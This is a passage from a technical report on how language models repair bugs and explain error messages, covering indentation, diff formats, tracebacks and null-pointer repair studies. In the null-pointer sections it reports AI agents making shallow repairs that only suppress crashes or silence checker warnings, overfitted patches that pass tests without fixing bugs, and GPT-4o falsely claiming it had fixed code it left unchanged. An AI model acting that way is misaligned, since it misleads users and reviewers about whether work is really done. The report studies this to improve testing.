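| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 17.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 7.4% | 2.7% | 16.1% | 17.0% |

Indentation can't fully explain the low Python scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro made fewer indentation errors than the other companies' models, yet it scored about as badly on Python when given only the function. When the prompt included the tests, four of the six models did better on Python than on Java, although a failing test doesn't show how far to indent a function. Either the low scores also had another cause, or the longer prompt also changed how the models laid out their answers.

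The results for one-line repairs fit the indentation explanation better. When the repair itself is easy, spacing mistakes should account for more of the failures. With the tests in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.5% on one-line Java bugs, against 42.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On one-line Python bugs, it scored only 24.8%, against Gemini's 63.8%. However, there were only 28 one-line Python bugs.

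### Telling a misunderstanding from a copying mistake

A model can understand a program and still return a misindented patch. Suppose `total` is the second of three methods in a class, so each of its lines needs four extra spaces of indentation. The model writes a correct function but starts it at the left margin, as it would in a chat. The software then pastes the function into the file as written, with the wrong indentation.

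The file still parses, but the class now ends after its first method, so `total` no longer belongs to it. The third method has become a function inside `total`, after the `return`, so it never runs. If the model instead moved only the `def` line to the margin, Python would fail to load the file. The unit tests fail in both cases, even though the repair was correct.

To separate the two kinds of failure, a tester can score each answer twice. The first score uses the answer as the model gave it. For the second, a script shifts the whole function left or right until its first line starts where the original did. The shift preserves each line's indentation relative to the others, so a model that put `s += price` after the loop still fails. If an answer passes only after the shift, the model probably repaired the function correctly but indented the whole function by the wrong amount.

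Another check is to ask the model a question it can answer without writing code, such as "Which lines run once for each price?" If it answers correctly about the original function but returns a misindented patch, it can interpret the indentation well enough.

Campos and colleagues suggest running a linter (a program that checks code for likely mistakes) or a formatter on the patches. An ordinary formatter isn't enough for the example above. Many formatters can't process a file that doesn't parse, and when a file does parse, they change its layout but not its structure, so the third method would stay inside `total`. The script has to realign the function before formatting.

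Which score to report depends on how the answers will be used. Someone who pastes them from a chat will often correct the alignment or have an editor that does. An automated tool without a realignment step will fail on misaligned answers, so the lower score is the right one for that tool.

### How the answer's format changes the score

The model need not return a whole function. It can return the whole file, or only the changes. A common way to write changes is a diff, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. Here is the repair of `total` as a diff that gives the line number:

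```diff
@@ -6 +6 @@
-s += price
+        s += price
```

If the model writes 5 instead of 6, software that relies only on the line number will replace `continue` and leave the faulty line in place. The file is then worse than before, even though the model identified the fault and wrote the correct new line.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, measured the effect of the format by training the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to answer in different ones. One of their five tests, HumanEvalFix, consists of bug repairs. The table gives the share of tasks that each version solved in a single attempt:

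| Format of the answer | Bug repair | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 65.8% | 57.1% |
| Numbered diff, changed lines only | 12.4% | 14.1% |
| Numbered diff with three lines of context | 39.6% | 33.2% |
| Quoted text, as little as identifies the place | 52.2% | 45.7% |
| Quoted text with at least three lines of context | 65.9% | 54.4% |
| Rewriting each changed function as a unit | 67.6% | 57.3% |

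On the same repair tasks, the model's score ranges from 12% to 68% depending on how it has to write its answer. Most of the drop comes from having to give line numbers in the answer. Numbering the lines of the input raised the average for the shortest format from 14.1% to 31.1%, still far below the model's score when it writes out the whole program.

Whole-program output avoids having to find the right place for an edit, but it is slow and expensive for long files, and it gives the model more chances to change something by accident. Cheng and colleagues also trained models to choose between a diff and the whole program, whichever was shorter. With diffs that rewrite complete blocks or functions, these models matched the accuracy of whole-program output and cut delay and cost by more than 30% each on long code.

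Many tools use a search-and-replace format, in which the model quotes the old text and then gives the new text. *SWE-Tester* (2026) uses this format because models often get line numbers wrong and because it can express any change to a file. The quoted text has to match the file, including its spaces. If Cheng and colleagues' software finds no exact match, it becomes less strict about spaces and blank lines.

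That kind of tolerance needs care when the fault is in the indentation. The old and new versions of `s += price` differ only in their leading spaces, so software that adjusted the new text to match the file's spacing would undo the repair. And if the same line appeared twice in a file at different depths, software that ignored leading spaces couldn't tell which one the edit was for.

The quoted text may also fail to match even when the model has made no mistake. *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization*, a post by the coding-tools company Sweep, describes how this can happen in JetBrains editors. Claude writes a function with stray spaces at the ends of some lines. The editor removes them when it saves the file, but Claude doesn't see the change. Claude then quotes the function as it originally wrote it, so the text doesn't match and the edit fails. A benchmark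 that recorded only the failed edit would count this as a coding error.

### Evidence from 2026

The models in the OCaml and Python studies are well out of date, and Cheng and colleagues trained models with at most 14 billion parameters. The penalty for quoting text instead of writing out the whole program was smaller for their largest model (1.7 points) than for their smallest (3.3 points), so it may be smaller still for today's leading systems.

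The edit tool still mattered for larger models early in 2026. In February, *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026) reported better coding results from 15 models after changing only the tool they used to edit files. This was one developer's test on one set of tasks, but it agrees with the controlled comparison by Cheng and colleagues.

In July, *LLVM-Bench* (2026) tested models and agents on problems in LLVM, a very large collection of software for building compilers, and recorded how far each incorrect patch got before it failed:

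| What happened to the incorrect patch | Share of incorrect patches |
|---|---|
| Could not be applied to the code | 64.2% |
| Applied, but the program did not build | 17.9% |
| Built, but changed the wrong file | 10.0% |
| Built, but changed the wrong lines of the right file | 7.4% |
| Changed the right lines, but failed the tests | 0.5% |

(The paper describes the patches that built as 17.88% of those that applied. Its figures for the last three rows add up to exactly 17.88%, however, so this is presumably a share of all the incorrect patches, as in the table.)

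Fewer than one in five incorrect patches produced a program that the tests could run on. Better formatting wouldn't necessarily fix the rest, since a patch that doesn't apply may also contain a bad idea. But a pass rate alone doesn't distinguish the five outcomes, which call for different remedies. A patch that doesn't apply may need only a different edit format, while a patch to the wrong file needs a model that understands the project better.

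*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (September 2026), a study of faulty repairs by language models, finds that patches that break compilation "remain non-negligible". Some violate the language's syntax, while others use names or outside code that the project doesn't have. Another 16.4% of the faulty repairs were overfitted, meaning they passed the available tests without fixing the bug.

Both of these studies concern bugs in established software projects, where a patch has to fit a lot of surrounding code, so they are poor evidence about a seven-line function in a chat. A model that can complete hours of software work will very probably restore a missing colon in `total`. Whether it puts `s += price` in the right place depends more on what the user says about the program's purpose. Even an agent that can run `total([4, 9, 3], 5)` needs someone to tell it that the answer should be 7.

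## Interpreting error messages

A file that parses can still crash when it runs, and the message Python prints may point to a line that has nothing wrong with it. Here is the correct `total` in a short script that asks the user for prices:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    s = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price <= limit:
            s += price
    return s

line = input("Prices: ")
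prices = line.split()
print(total(prices, 5))
```

If the user types `4 9 3`, the script stops with this traceback (slightly shortened):

```
File "shop.py", line 10, in <module>
    print(total(prices, 5))
File "shop.py", line 4, in total
    if price <= limit:
TypeError: '<=' not supported between instances of 'str' and 'int'
```

`str` is Python's name for text and `int` its name for a whole number. `input` always returns text, and `split` cuts it into pieces of text, so `prices` holds `"4"`, `"9"` and `"3"` instead of numbers. The error occurs only on line 4, when the program tries to compare one of them with 5. The mistake is on line 9, which should have converted the pieces to numbers, but line 9 doesn't appear in the traceback.

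Errors of this type are common among beginners. *How Novices Learn to Code With AI*, a 2026 poster based on 54,753 submission logs from introductory university programming, lists `TypeError` among the four most frequent errors. (A missing price causes nearly the same message, with `NoneType` in place of `str`.)

### Four parts of an explanation

Someone who asks "What does this error mean?" may want the message in plain words, the cause, a repair, or enough understanding to avoid the mistake next time. A tester can score each of these separately:

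| Part | A good answer for this script | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the message | "Python tried to check whether a piece of text is at most 5, and it can't compare text with a number." | Rubric: gives the failed comparison and both types, and says nothing false |
| Locating the cause | "Line 9 splits the input but leaves each piece as text." | Identifies the missing conversion, not just the line that crashed |
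| Proposing a repair | `prices = [int(p) for p in line.split()]` | The repaired script passes its tests |
| Teaching the concept | "`input` returns text even when the user types digits, so convert it before doing arithmetic." | The learner can fix a new program with the same mistake |

A model can restate the message accurately and still get the cause wrong. If it assumes the mistake is on line 4, it may suggest `if int(price) <= limit`. The comparison then works, but the script crashes on line 5 because Python can't add text to a number.

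A worse repair changes the comparison to `price <= str(limit)` and the addition to `s += int(price)`. For the prices 4, 9 and 3, the script correctly prints 7. But Python compares text character by character, so `"12"` counts as less than `"5"`, and for 4, 12 and 3 the script prints 19 instead of 7. The tests for this scenario therefore need a two-digit price.

The goals of repairing code and teaching students can also conflict. Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap*, graded explanations of students' errors in C on eight yes-or-no criteria. Five concern whether the explanation is correct, relevant, complete, clear and suitable for a novice. An explanation meets the other three by withholding the solution, leaving room for the student to think and including a guiding question or statement. One that supplied the corrected line 9 would lose marks, although a programmer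 in a hurry would want that correction. A single combined score is hard to interpret unless the tester says who the explanation is for.

### The 2022 Codex study

Researchers have been trying to make error messages friendlier to beginners since the 1960s, mostly by rewording them by hand. Leinonen, Reeves and colleagues (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Enhance Programming Error Messages*, tried having a model do it. They took nine Python messages that earlier work had found especially hard to read and wrote three programs that triggered each one. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, then explained each program's error three times. Two researchers who had taught introductory programming rated all 81 answers:

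| Judgement | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Contains an explanation | 84% |
| Contains a correct explanation | 48% |
| Suggests a repair | 70% |
| Suggests a correct repair | 33% |
| Improves on the original message | 54% |

When Codex did suggest a repair, then, it was right a little under half the time.

These averages depend partly on the temperature setting. The researchers generated one answer per program at a temperature of 0 and two at 0.7, which makes the output more random. Raters judged the explanation correct about 67% of the time at 0 and 39% of the time at 0.7. The overall figure of 48% therefore understates how often Codex's explanations were correct at the lower temperature.

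Some of the wrong answers gave false advice about indentation. One program ended with `while True:` and nothing inside the loop. Codex answered that the code was not indented enough and advised adding spaces or tabs to the start of each line. This would have left the loop unfinished and caused another error by indenting the first line of the file. The mistake in a second program was writing `If` and `Else` with capital letters, but Codex again suggested that the problem was indentation.

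Leinonen and colleagues noticed that these answers were worded as confidently as the correct ones. Beginners often have trouble with indentation, so they would have little reason to doubt the advice. Following it could also add a logic error that triggers no error message.

The ratings also suggest that a wrong explanation can seem helpful, even to experienced teachers who have the program in front of them. For the message "EOL while scanning string literal", which usually means a missing quotation mark, the raters gave 18 judgements on each question. They marked 9 answers as improvements on the original message, but only 4 as having a correct explanation and 3 as having a correct repair. So in at least two cases, a rater judged an answer to be an improvement even though it had neither a correct explanation nor a correct repair.

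Later models are much more accurate. Lee Solano and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 could explain 90% of compile-time errors, which appear before a program runs, and 75% of run-time errors. In Lee Solano and colleagues' own test, experienced teaching staff judged 92% of GPT-4.1's explanations correct. The three studies used different errors, and the ones given to Codex were chosen because they were hard to read, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But GPT-4.1 is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so false explanations are probably now uncommon for short student programs.

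### What the model needs to see

If a user pastes only the last line of the traceback, a model can restate the error but can only guess at its cause, since code can end up comparing text with a number for many reasons. If the user also includes the function `total`, the model can see which comparison failed. It needs the calling code to see that the input was never converted to a number.

The values of the variables help too. For example, the quotation marks in `price = '4'` show that the price is text. Lee Solano and colleagues gave their models the program, the original error, the variables and the chain of calls. They cite Santos and colleagues, who found that adding the source code improved explanations.

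Agents also depend on clear messages. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) gave models access to a compiler, the program that checks and translates code, so that they could correct their own work. They repaired errors more easily when the message clearly gave the faulty line and the problem, as it did for syntax errors. They had more trouble when the message was ambiguous, particularly in combination with the earlier conversation. The traceback for `total` falls between these cases because it clearly identifies line 4 but does not fully identify the fault.

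Examples in the prompt have mixed effects. Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju cite earlier studies in which concise prompts, source code and controlled examples made explanations clearer or repairs more specific in some settings. But in their own pilot tests, including one or more worked examples biased the model towards those examples and made its explanations less general, so they decided to use none. A tester who adds an example about converting text to numbers should check that the model doesn't start reporting unconverted text in programs with other faults.

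Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task, helps small models most. Lee Solano and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write explanations for 40,000 errors from students' C programs, then trained three open models on them. Four teachers ranked eight explanations of each of 100 other errors, without knowing which model had written which. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best and 8 is worst:

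| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.13 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.50 | 4.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09 | – |

Fine-tuning moved the two small models up by more than a full place but barely changed the larger Qwen model's position. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B came last of the eight, behind even the explanations students had originally received from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini.

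The researchers also had three models judge explanations of 8,000 errors, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The models rated 97% of GPT-4.1's explanations correct and 82% of those from the older OpenAI models, a gap of 15 points. The teachers, who rated a smaller sample, put the figures at 92% and 86%, a gap of 6 points. The different samples may explain some of this discrepancy, but GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges and may favour explanations like its own.

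### Do people fix more bugs?

These scores rate the explanation but don't measure whether a person who reads it can fix the program. Several experiments have measured this, with different results.

Santos and Becker (2024), in *Not the Silver Bullet*, asked 106 students to fix six faulty C programs. For each program, a student saw one of three messages, chosen at random: the compiler's own, one written by an expert, or an explanation by GPT-4. Students worked faster with GPT-4's explanations than with the compiler's messages on only one of the six programs, and slower on another.

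Students fixed programs fastest with the handwritten messages and also rated them highest. Since these messages helped, GPT-4's poor results can't be explained by students ignoring error messages and fixing programs by reading the code. Lee Solano and colleagues attribute those results largely to the structure and detail of GPT-4's explanations, because earlier research had found long explanations unhelpful.

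Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju published a similar experiment in Python, *Beyond the Traceback*, in August 2026. They recruited 103 people online, all with some Python experience, and divided them into a less and a more proficient group based on a short quiz and years of experience. Each person tried to fix one of four programs and saw one of three kinds of message: Python's own, a short rewrite of about 25 words that hinted at the repair, or a longer rewrite of three to five sentences with more guidance. A repair counted if it passed hidden tests within three attempts.

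People rated the rewrites better, especially the short ones, which they found easier to read, less demanding and less authoritarian in tone. But the researchers found no statistically significant gain in the number of people who fixed the program, the time they took or the attempts they needed. The counts below follow from the percentages and group sizes in the paper:

| Message | Less proficient | More proficient | Everyone |
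|---|---|---|---|
| Python's own | 6 of 13 | 15 of 22 | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Short rewrite | 7 of 13 | 18 of 22 | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Longer rewrite | 5 of 12 | 19 of 21 | 24 of 33 (73%) |

The experiment was too small to establish whether the rewrites helped. Of all the people who saw a rewrite, 72% fixed their program, 12 points more than in the group that saw Python's own messages. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 19 points, so the true effect could be anything from a 7-point loss to a 31-point gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 72%, the researchers would have needed about 240 people in each group.

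Another weakness of the time measurements is that they include only people who succeeded. If a good message helps some slower programmers finish when they would otherwise have given up, their long times raise the average and make the message look less helpful than it was.

The choice of model also limits the conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B wrote all the rewrites, and it came last in the teachers' ranking before fine-tuning. That ranking was for C and used a different prompt, but it is a good reason not to apply the result to a leading model of 2026. Moraru and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B partly because they could run it themselves and get reproducible answers.

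For one of the four programs, Python's own message pointed to the wrong line. Only 3 of the 9 people who saw that message fixed the program, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw a rewritten message. On the other three programs, 18 of 26 people (69%) succeeded with Python's messages and 38 of 51 (75%) with rewritten ones. With so few people, the larger gap on the first program could be due to chance, and the researchers draw no conclusions from single programs. Still, the gap fits the idea that an explanation helps mainly by supplying information missing from the original message. Rewording "'<=' not supported between instances of 'str' and 'int'" makes the problem on line 4 easier to understand, but pointing to line 9 saves the reader from having to search for the mistake.

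### The large course experiment

*A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1* (Wang, Mitchell and Piech, 2024) compared standard error messages with several improved kinds, including explanations that an OpenAI GPT model wrote as the errors occurred. The randomised controlled trial (RCT) took place in a free online Python course with 8,762 students from 146 countries. (CS1 is a common name for a first programming course.)

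Students who saw the GPT explanations repeated an error on their next attempt 23.1% less often than students who saw standard messages, and needed 34.8% fewer additional attempts to resolve it. These are relative reductions, so a 40% repeat rate, for example, would fall to about 31%. The GPT explanations did better than every other kind of message in the trial, and their benefit did not differ significantly between students from different socioeconomic and demographic backgrounds.

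Sample size partly explains the apparent conflict with the two smaller experiments. An effect that is obvious among thousands of students can easily be missed among 103 people who each fix one program, and in that study the people who saw rewritten messages did fix more programs.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. The one in the course mainly measured whether the same error came back. In the `total` example, a student who changes line 4 to `if int(price) <= limit` fixes the failed comparison, but the script still crashes. Depending on how the tester groups errors, that could count as progress or as another `TypeError`. Moraru and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring a correct program. Santos and Becker measured time, and a student who reads a long explanation and gets the fix right the first time may take longer than one who makes two quick guesses.

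The code also differed. Students in the course were mostly fixing programs they had just written, so they knew what each line was for and only needed to learn what had gone wrong. People in the smaller experiments first had to understand someone else's program, and an explanation of the error does little to help with that. The languages, models and prompts differed too. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributes.

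### What happens when the help stops

In *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*, Pankiewicz and Baker (2024) tested whether students in a first-semester C# course repeated mistakes they had already fixed with help. When a student's program failed to compile, GPT-4 gave a hint that explained the error, suggested a fix and added a sentence on the underlying concept. Students received these hints only in the first half of each module, and a control group never received them.

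Only 25 students rated the hints, and 56% of them generally found the hints very or extremely useful. While the hints were available, results for the six most common errors were mixed, and students with hints did slightly worse than the control group on missing semicolons. In the second half of the modules, without hints, those students did better than the control group on five of the six errors.

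The exception was a failed conversion between data types, the error most like the one in `total`. A missing semicolon has the same fix every time, but to fix a type error the student has to work out what kind of value each variable holds. Pankiewicz and Baker suggest that the hints may not have helped students learn to resolve more complex errors.

However, the apparent lasting benefit on the other five is uncertain, because it comes from comparing error rates in charts, without significance tests, and only 61 of the 97 beginners submitted anything. Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming*, analysed 257 students of all levels, apparently from the same course. With GPT-4's help, students' final scores were about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale, and students were 2.5 percentage points less likely to make seven or more submissions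 without solving the problem.

Once the help stopped, none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The estimated advantage in final scores fell to 1.6 points, and the students who had received help were slightly more likely to get stuck than those who hadn't. They may still have learned something, since a small benefit could have gone undetected. But students' success with an explanation on the screen is not a substitute for a test of learning.

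### Scoring the next repair

Observing what a person does next with the program tests an explanation better than a rating alone. For the `total` script, a tester could randomly show learners either the traceback alone or the traceback with a model's explanation, then record what they change. The tests should include both `4 9 3` and `4 12 3`, which must each give 7. The tester should also record which line each learner edited, because someone who keeps changing line 4 has probably understood the message but not the cause.

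A third group should get a message written by a good teacher, as in Santos and Becker's experiment. If the teacher's message doesn't help either, the program may be too easy or too hard to show a difference between explanations. The timing results should include people who gave up, for instance by giving the share of each group that had finished after five minutes.

*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) followed 215 students whose incorrect Python submissions received a short hint from GPT-4o-mini, a test case the program should fail, or no AI feedback. The hints addressed incorrect programs in general, not just error messages. GPT-4.1 judged 92.5% of a sample of 442 hints helpful, but the next submission passed more tests 34.5% of the time after a hint, compared with 31.4% without AI feedback, and the differences between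 the groups were not significant. A single attempt is a noisy measure, however.

The hints looked better over a longer series of attempts. The odds that a student would eventually solve the problem were about 2.3 times as high with hints as without AI feedback. Heickal and Lan treat this as an association rather than proof that the hints caused it, because students received feedback only after a failed submission. But a beginner may need more than one try to act on good advice, so a tester should look at the first edit and also follow learners until they solve the problem or stop.

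Ratings are still worth collecting. A learner who finds a message hostile or confusing may stop reading such messages, and an experiment with one program per person would not detect that. Ratings and repairs should be reported separately, so that a pleasant but wrong explanation doesn't score well overall.

Teaching needs a test of its own, some days later and without help. The new program should contain the same misunderstanding but look different:

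```python
age = input("Age: ")
if age >= 18:
    print("Adult ticket")
```

A learner who understood that `input` returns text will convert `age` before comparing it, but one who remembers only that `split` needed an `int` around it can't apply that fix here, because this code doesn't use `split`.

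## Finding the cause of a null-pointer error

A null can cause a crash far from the mistake that produced it. A program can store a null and pass it between functions without error, and it crashes only when a line needs a real value.

Here is a Java version of `total`, along with a function that looks up the prices:

```java
static List<Integer> findPrices(Map<String, Integer> catalogue, List<String> order) {
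    List<Integer> prices = new ArrayList<>();
    for (String name : order) {
        prices.add(catalogue.get(name));
    }
    return prices;
}

static int total(List<Integer> prices, int limit) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int price : prices) {
        if (price <= limit) {
            s += price;
        }
    }
    return s;
}
```

A Java list can't hold plain whole numbers (`int`), so this one holds `Integer` objects, any of which can be null. The loop header in `total` converts each object to an `int`. This conversion, called unboxing, fails if the object is null.

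Take the earlier order for "tea", "jam" and "rcie", with tea at 4, jam at 9 and rice at 3 in the catalogue. The lookup of "rcie" returns null, which `findPrices` adds to the list before finishing normally. With a limit of 5, `total` accepts the 4, skips the 9 and crashes in the loop header when it reaches the null. (The Python version gets as far as the `if`, because Python has no unboxing.) Recent versions of Java give this message:

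`Cannot invoke "java.lang.Integer.intValue()" because the return value of "java.util.Iterator.next()" is null`

Neither `intValue` nor `next` appears in the program, because Java adds both when it compiles the loop. The stack trace lists only the calls still in progress at the crash, so it doesn't include `findPrices`, which has already returned.

So the program crashes in the loop header, the null comes from `catalogue.get(name)`, and the mistake is a misspelling in the order.

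### Tracing a null back to its origin

In *Casper*, Cornu, Barr and colleagues (2015) examined 14 null-pointer bugs from six Java projects. In 7 of them, the place that needed fixing did not appear in the stack trace. Their tool, Casper, replaces each null with a "ghost", an object that behaves like a null but records where the null came from and how it moved through the program. Casper produced this history for 13 of the 14 bugs. It failed on the other because the null was stored as an `Integer`, a built-in type that Casper could not modify, so it would presumably fail on `total` too.

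Even a complete history of the null may not lead to the mistake. In one bug, a function searched for the group of points nearest to a given point. It started with null as its answer and replaced it whenever it found a closer group. But the distance calculation used the wrong type of number and returned NaN ("not a number"). Comparisons with NaN are always false, so the function never found a closer group and returned the initial null. The developers fixed the distance calculation, which involved no nulls.

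The fix for the 7 simplest bugs was a null check just before the line that crashed. Such a check is therefore sometimes right, but 14 bugs are too few to estimate how often.

### Four repairs with different results

There are at least four ways to stop the crash in `total`. The table shows what each does to this order, including the average of the accepted prices in case the program also reports one:

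| Repair | Total | Average | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the missing price | 4 | 4 | Items without a price should not count |
| Count it as 0 | 4 | 2 | A missing price means the item is free |
| Reject the list | Error | Error | No answer is better than a wrong one |
| Fix the lookup by correcting "rcie" | 7 | 3.5 | The customer wanted rice |

Skipping a missing price and counting it as 0 give the same total but different averages, because the 0 counts as another accepted price. If the only other price is 4, the average is 4 ÷ 1 when the missing price is skipped and 4 ÷ 2 when it is counted as 0. No number of tests that check only the total can distinguish the two repairs.

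If the program rejects the list, an error raised in `findPrices` is more useful than one raised in `total`. `total` can report only that the third price is missing, but `findPrices` still has the name and can report "No price for rcie". The error then appears where the null originates, and the misspelling is easy to spot.

Correcting the spelling is the only repair that gives 7, but the program will crash again on the next misspelled name. A good answer would point out the misspelling and ask what the program should do with unknown items, unless the user has already said.

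### How often models find the cause

Models seem to learn to satisfy many of the Python type checker's requirements within a function before they learn to follow nulls through a whole program. A March 2025 test of 15 short programs found this order by comparing how models of different sizes, at different stages of training, completed code with values that might be null. In the shop example, a model at the earlier stage might check a price straight after looking it up but not handle the null that `total` can receive from `findPrices`. With only 15 programs, the test is better evidence about the order of learning than about how often a current model fails.

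*Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (Al Fahim, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, diagnosed 492 crashes of all kinds in Java projects. In one setting, the model received the crash report and the methods in the stack trace. In the other, it could also explore code that called those methods or was called by them.

People checked the diagnoses of 100 crashes. The model gave the complete cause for 46 crashes when it saw only the methods in the stack trace, and for 58 when it could explore. In both settings, it named the method that crashed in all 100 cases.

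Other measures suggest that exploring helped less than this. A model that judged all 492 diagnoses rated the cause complete in 34% of cases without exploration and 35% with it. In 40% of cases without exploration and 43% with it, the diagnosis named a method that the developers later changed.

Models also often produce bad repairs because they misidentify the cause. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai and colleagues examined 812 repairs by hand and judged that 72.7% were not properly grounded in the evidence the model had. In 45.9% of these, the model had located the cause wrongly.

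Asking a model to check its own explanation may not help. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes a Java function that generates random text without checking whether an array of characters is null or empty. ThinkRepair, a repair system based on a language model, wrongly attributed the bug to a condition that tests whether two other variables are 0. In a follow-up, the model repeated the wrong explanation and confirmed that it applied to the program.

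A better check is to ask for a prediction that the tester can verify. For the shop program, the tester could ask which name in the order leads to the crash and what would happen without it. If a model attributes the crash to the `if` line, that explanation gives no good reason to answer "rcie".

### Repairs that only stop the crash

Newer models are good at stopping crashes, but they don't always fix the cause. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.2 on 178 security bugs in C and C++ projects. For 153 of the bugs, its repair prevented the original crash, passed the project's tests and withstood 12 hours of automatically generated variations on the crashing input.

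Graduate students with experience in security research then read the 153 repairs and judged that 34 (22%) treated only the symptom. Of those 34, 13 just added a guard where the program crashed. Only 18 of the 178 bugs were null-pointer errors, so the share of repairs that treat only the symptom could be quite different for that type of bug.

The researchers' own system, Kumushi, gives the same model a ranked list of functions likely to be involved in the bug. Its repairs passed the automatic checks on 152 bugs, nearly the same number as Codex's, but only 23 of them treated just the symptom. On the 144 bugs where both systems' repairs passed, reviewers who didn't know which system had written each repair preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times. The list of functions may not explain all of the difference, because Kumushi's instructions also included advice on writing good repairs.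 Kumushi cost about $4 per bug, compared with 86 cents for Codex.

In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap on 534 Linux kernel bugs. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes, but its repair matched the developers' in 20% of cases. The share of valid repairs lies between these figures, since a repair can differ from the developers' and still be correct.

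When an agent using Gemini 3 Pro could check whether its edits had stopped the crash, it stopped 75% of crashes, up from 58%. But the share of repairs that matched the developers' rose just from 15.0% to 15.3%. This suggests that many of the additional repairs only suppressed the crash.

Two kinds of shallow repair were common: returning early to avoid the failing code, and giving a variable a valid value to prevent the error. Counting a missing price as 0 is an example of the second kind, unless the shop treats unpriced items as free.

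A model can also wrongly report that it has fixed a bug. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, asked GPT-4o to fix a null-pointer bug in Collections-C, a library of data structures. The code compared a stored key with the requested one, but the stored key could be null. GPT-4o left all three affected functions unchanged but confidently reported that it had fixed the problem.

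The developers fixed the error by adding a null check just before the comparison. This was reasonable because the table could legitimately contain a null key, whereas a null price in the shop program comes from a failed lookup.

This single example from an old model doesn't show how often such false claims occur. Testers can easily guard against them by comparing the returned code with the original and including at least one test that the faulty program fails, since unchanged code will still pass every test it passed before.

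### Removing warnings without breaking the program

A nullability checker looks for possible null-pointer errors without running the program. Programmers write `@Nullable` beside anything that may be null, and the checker generally assumes that everything else is never null. It enforces two rules:

- The program must check a possibly null value before using it as an object.
- The program must not put a possibly null value where the code promises a real one.

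If the checker tracks what lists contain, the second rule produces a warning at `prices.add(catalogue.get(name))`. The null enters the list there, so the warning is closer to the mistake than the crash is.

Introducing a checker to an old project produces many warnings. Another tool can remove most of them by adding `@Nullable` in the right places, but the rest need changes to the code or are false alarms. Karimipour, Joos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors*, worked through 200 of these remaining warnings by hand and turned their decisions into a flowchart. Their system, NullRepair, follows it for each warning:

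1. If a standard safe rewrite fits, use it. For example, `x.equals(y)` crashes when `x` is null, but `Objects.equals(x, y)` does not.
2. Otherwise, ask a language model whether the warning is a false alarm. The model first sees only the method concerned and can ask for more code. If it says yes, NullRepair marks the value as never null at that point, which silences the warning.
3. If the warning is real and adding `@Nullable` would resolve it, add it and run the checker again. Any new warnings go through the same steps.
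4. If none of this works, find places where the project already handles the same value safely, show them to the model and ask for a similar repair.

In one example, a program needs the centre of a map that may not exist. Another part of the project returns the point (−1, −1) in that case, so NullRepair's fix does the same. The existing code shows how the developers want to handle a missing map, which the checker's rules can't show.

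Karimipour and colleagues tested NullRepair on 1,119 warnings in 12 Java projects. They compared it with a single prompt per warning and with mini-SWE-agent, a general coding agent. All three used GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

| | NullRepair | Single prompt | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings removed | 63% | 72% | 78% |
| Projects with test failures | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Tests that failed, of 15,003 | 35 | 2,822 | 1,233 |
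| Repairs rated likely acceptable, of 75 | 29 | 16 | 18 |
| Repairs rated likely unacceptable, of 75 | 30 | 45 | 39 |

NullRepair removed the fewest warnings but did the least damage to the programs. The number of warnings removed is a poor score because removing a warning can break the program. For example, one method searched for a channel and returned null if there wasn't one. Both the single prompt and the agent replaced that null with an exception, which satisfied the checker. But another method created a new channel only when it received null, so after the change it could never create one. NullRepair ran out of attempts and left the code unchanged, which was the better result even though it counted as a failure.

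A wrong default value can be harder to notice. In another class, a null status could mean that a task was not yet initialised. The competing methods gave such a task the default status "scheduled", so the program could treat an uninitialised task as scheduled.

The test results need some caution because the general agent was told how to check its work with the build and the nullability checker, but not to run the project's tests. Running them might have let it catch many of the failures. The number of failed tests is also less informative than it looks, because one bad change can break hundreds of tests. One project, jadx, accounts for about half of the agent's failures.

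In some of the projects, passing every test isn't strong evidence either. The largest, libgdx, had 453 of the 1,119 warnings but only 98 tests, and another project had just one test.

Three of the researchers gave the ratings in the last two rows without knowing which method had produced which repair. They often disagreed at first (kappa was only 0.18), mostly by one point on a three-point scale, and settled their differences by discussion.

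The reviewers rated 40% of NullRepair's own repairs likely unacceptable. NullRepair also misclassified 15 of the 75 warnings in this sample. It classified 6 of the 33 real warnings as false alarms, and the program could still crash if those were silenced. It also classified 9 of the 42 false alarms as real.

### What a null-pointer scenario needs

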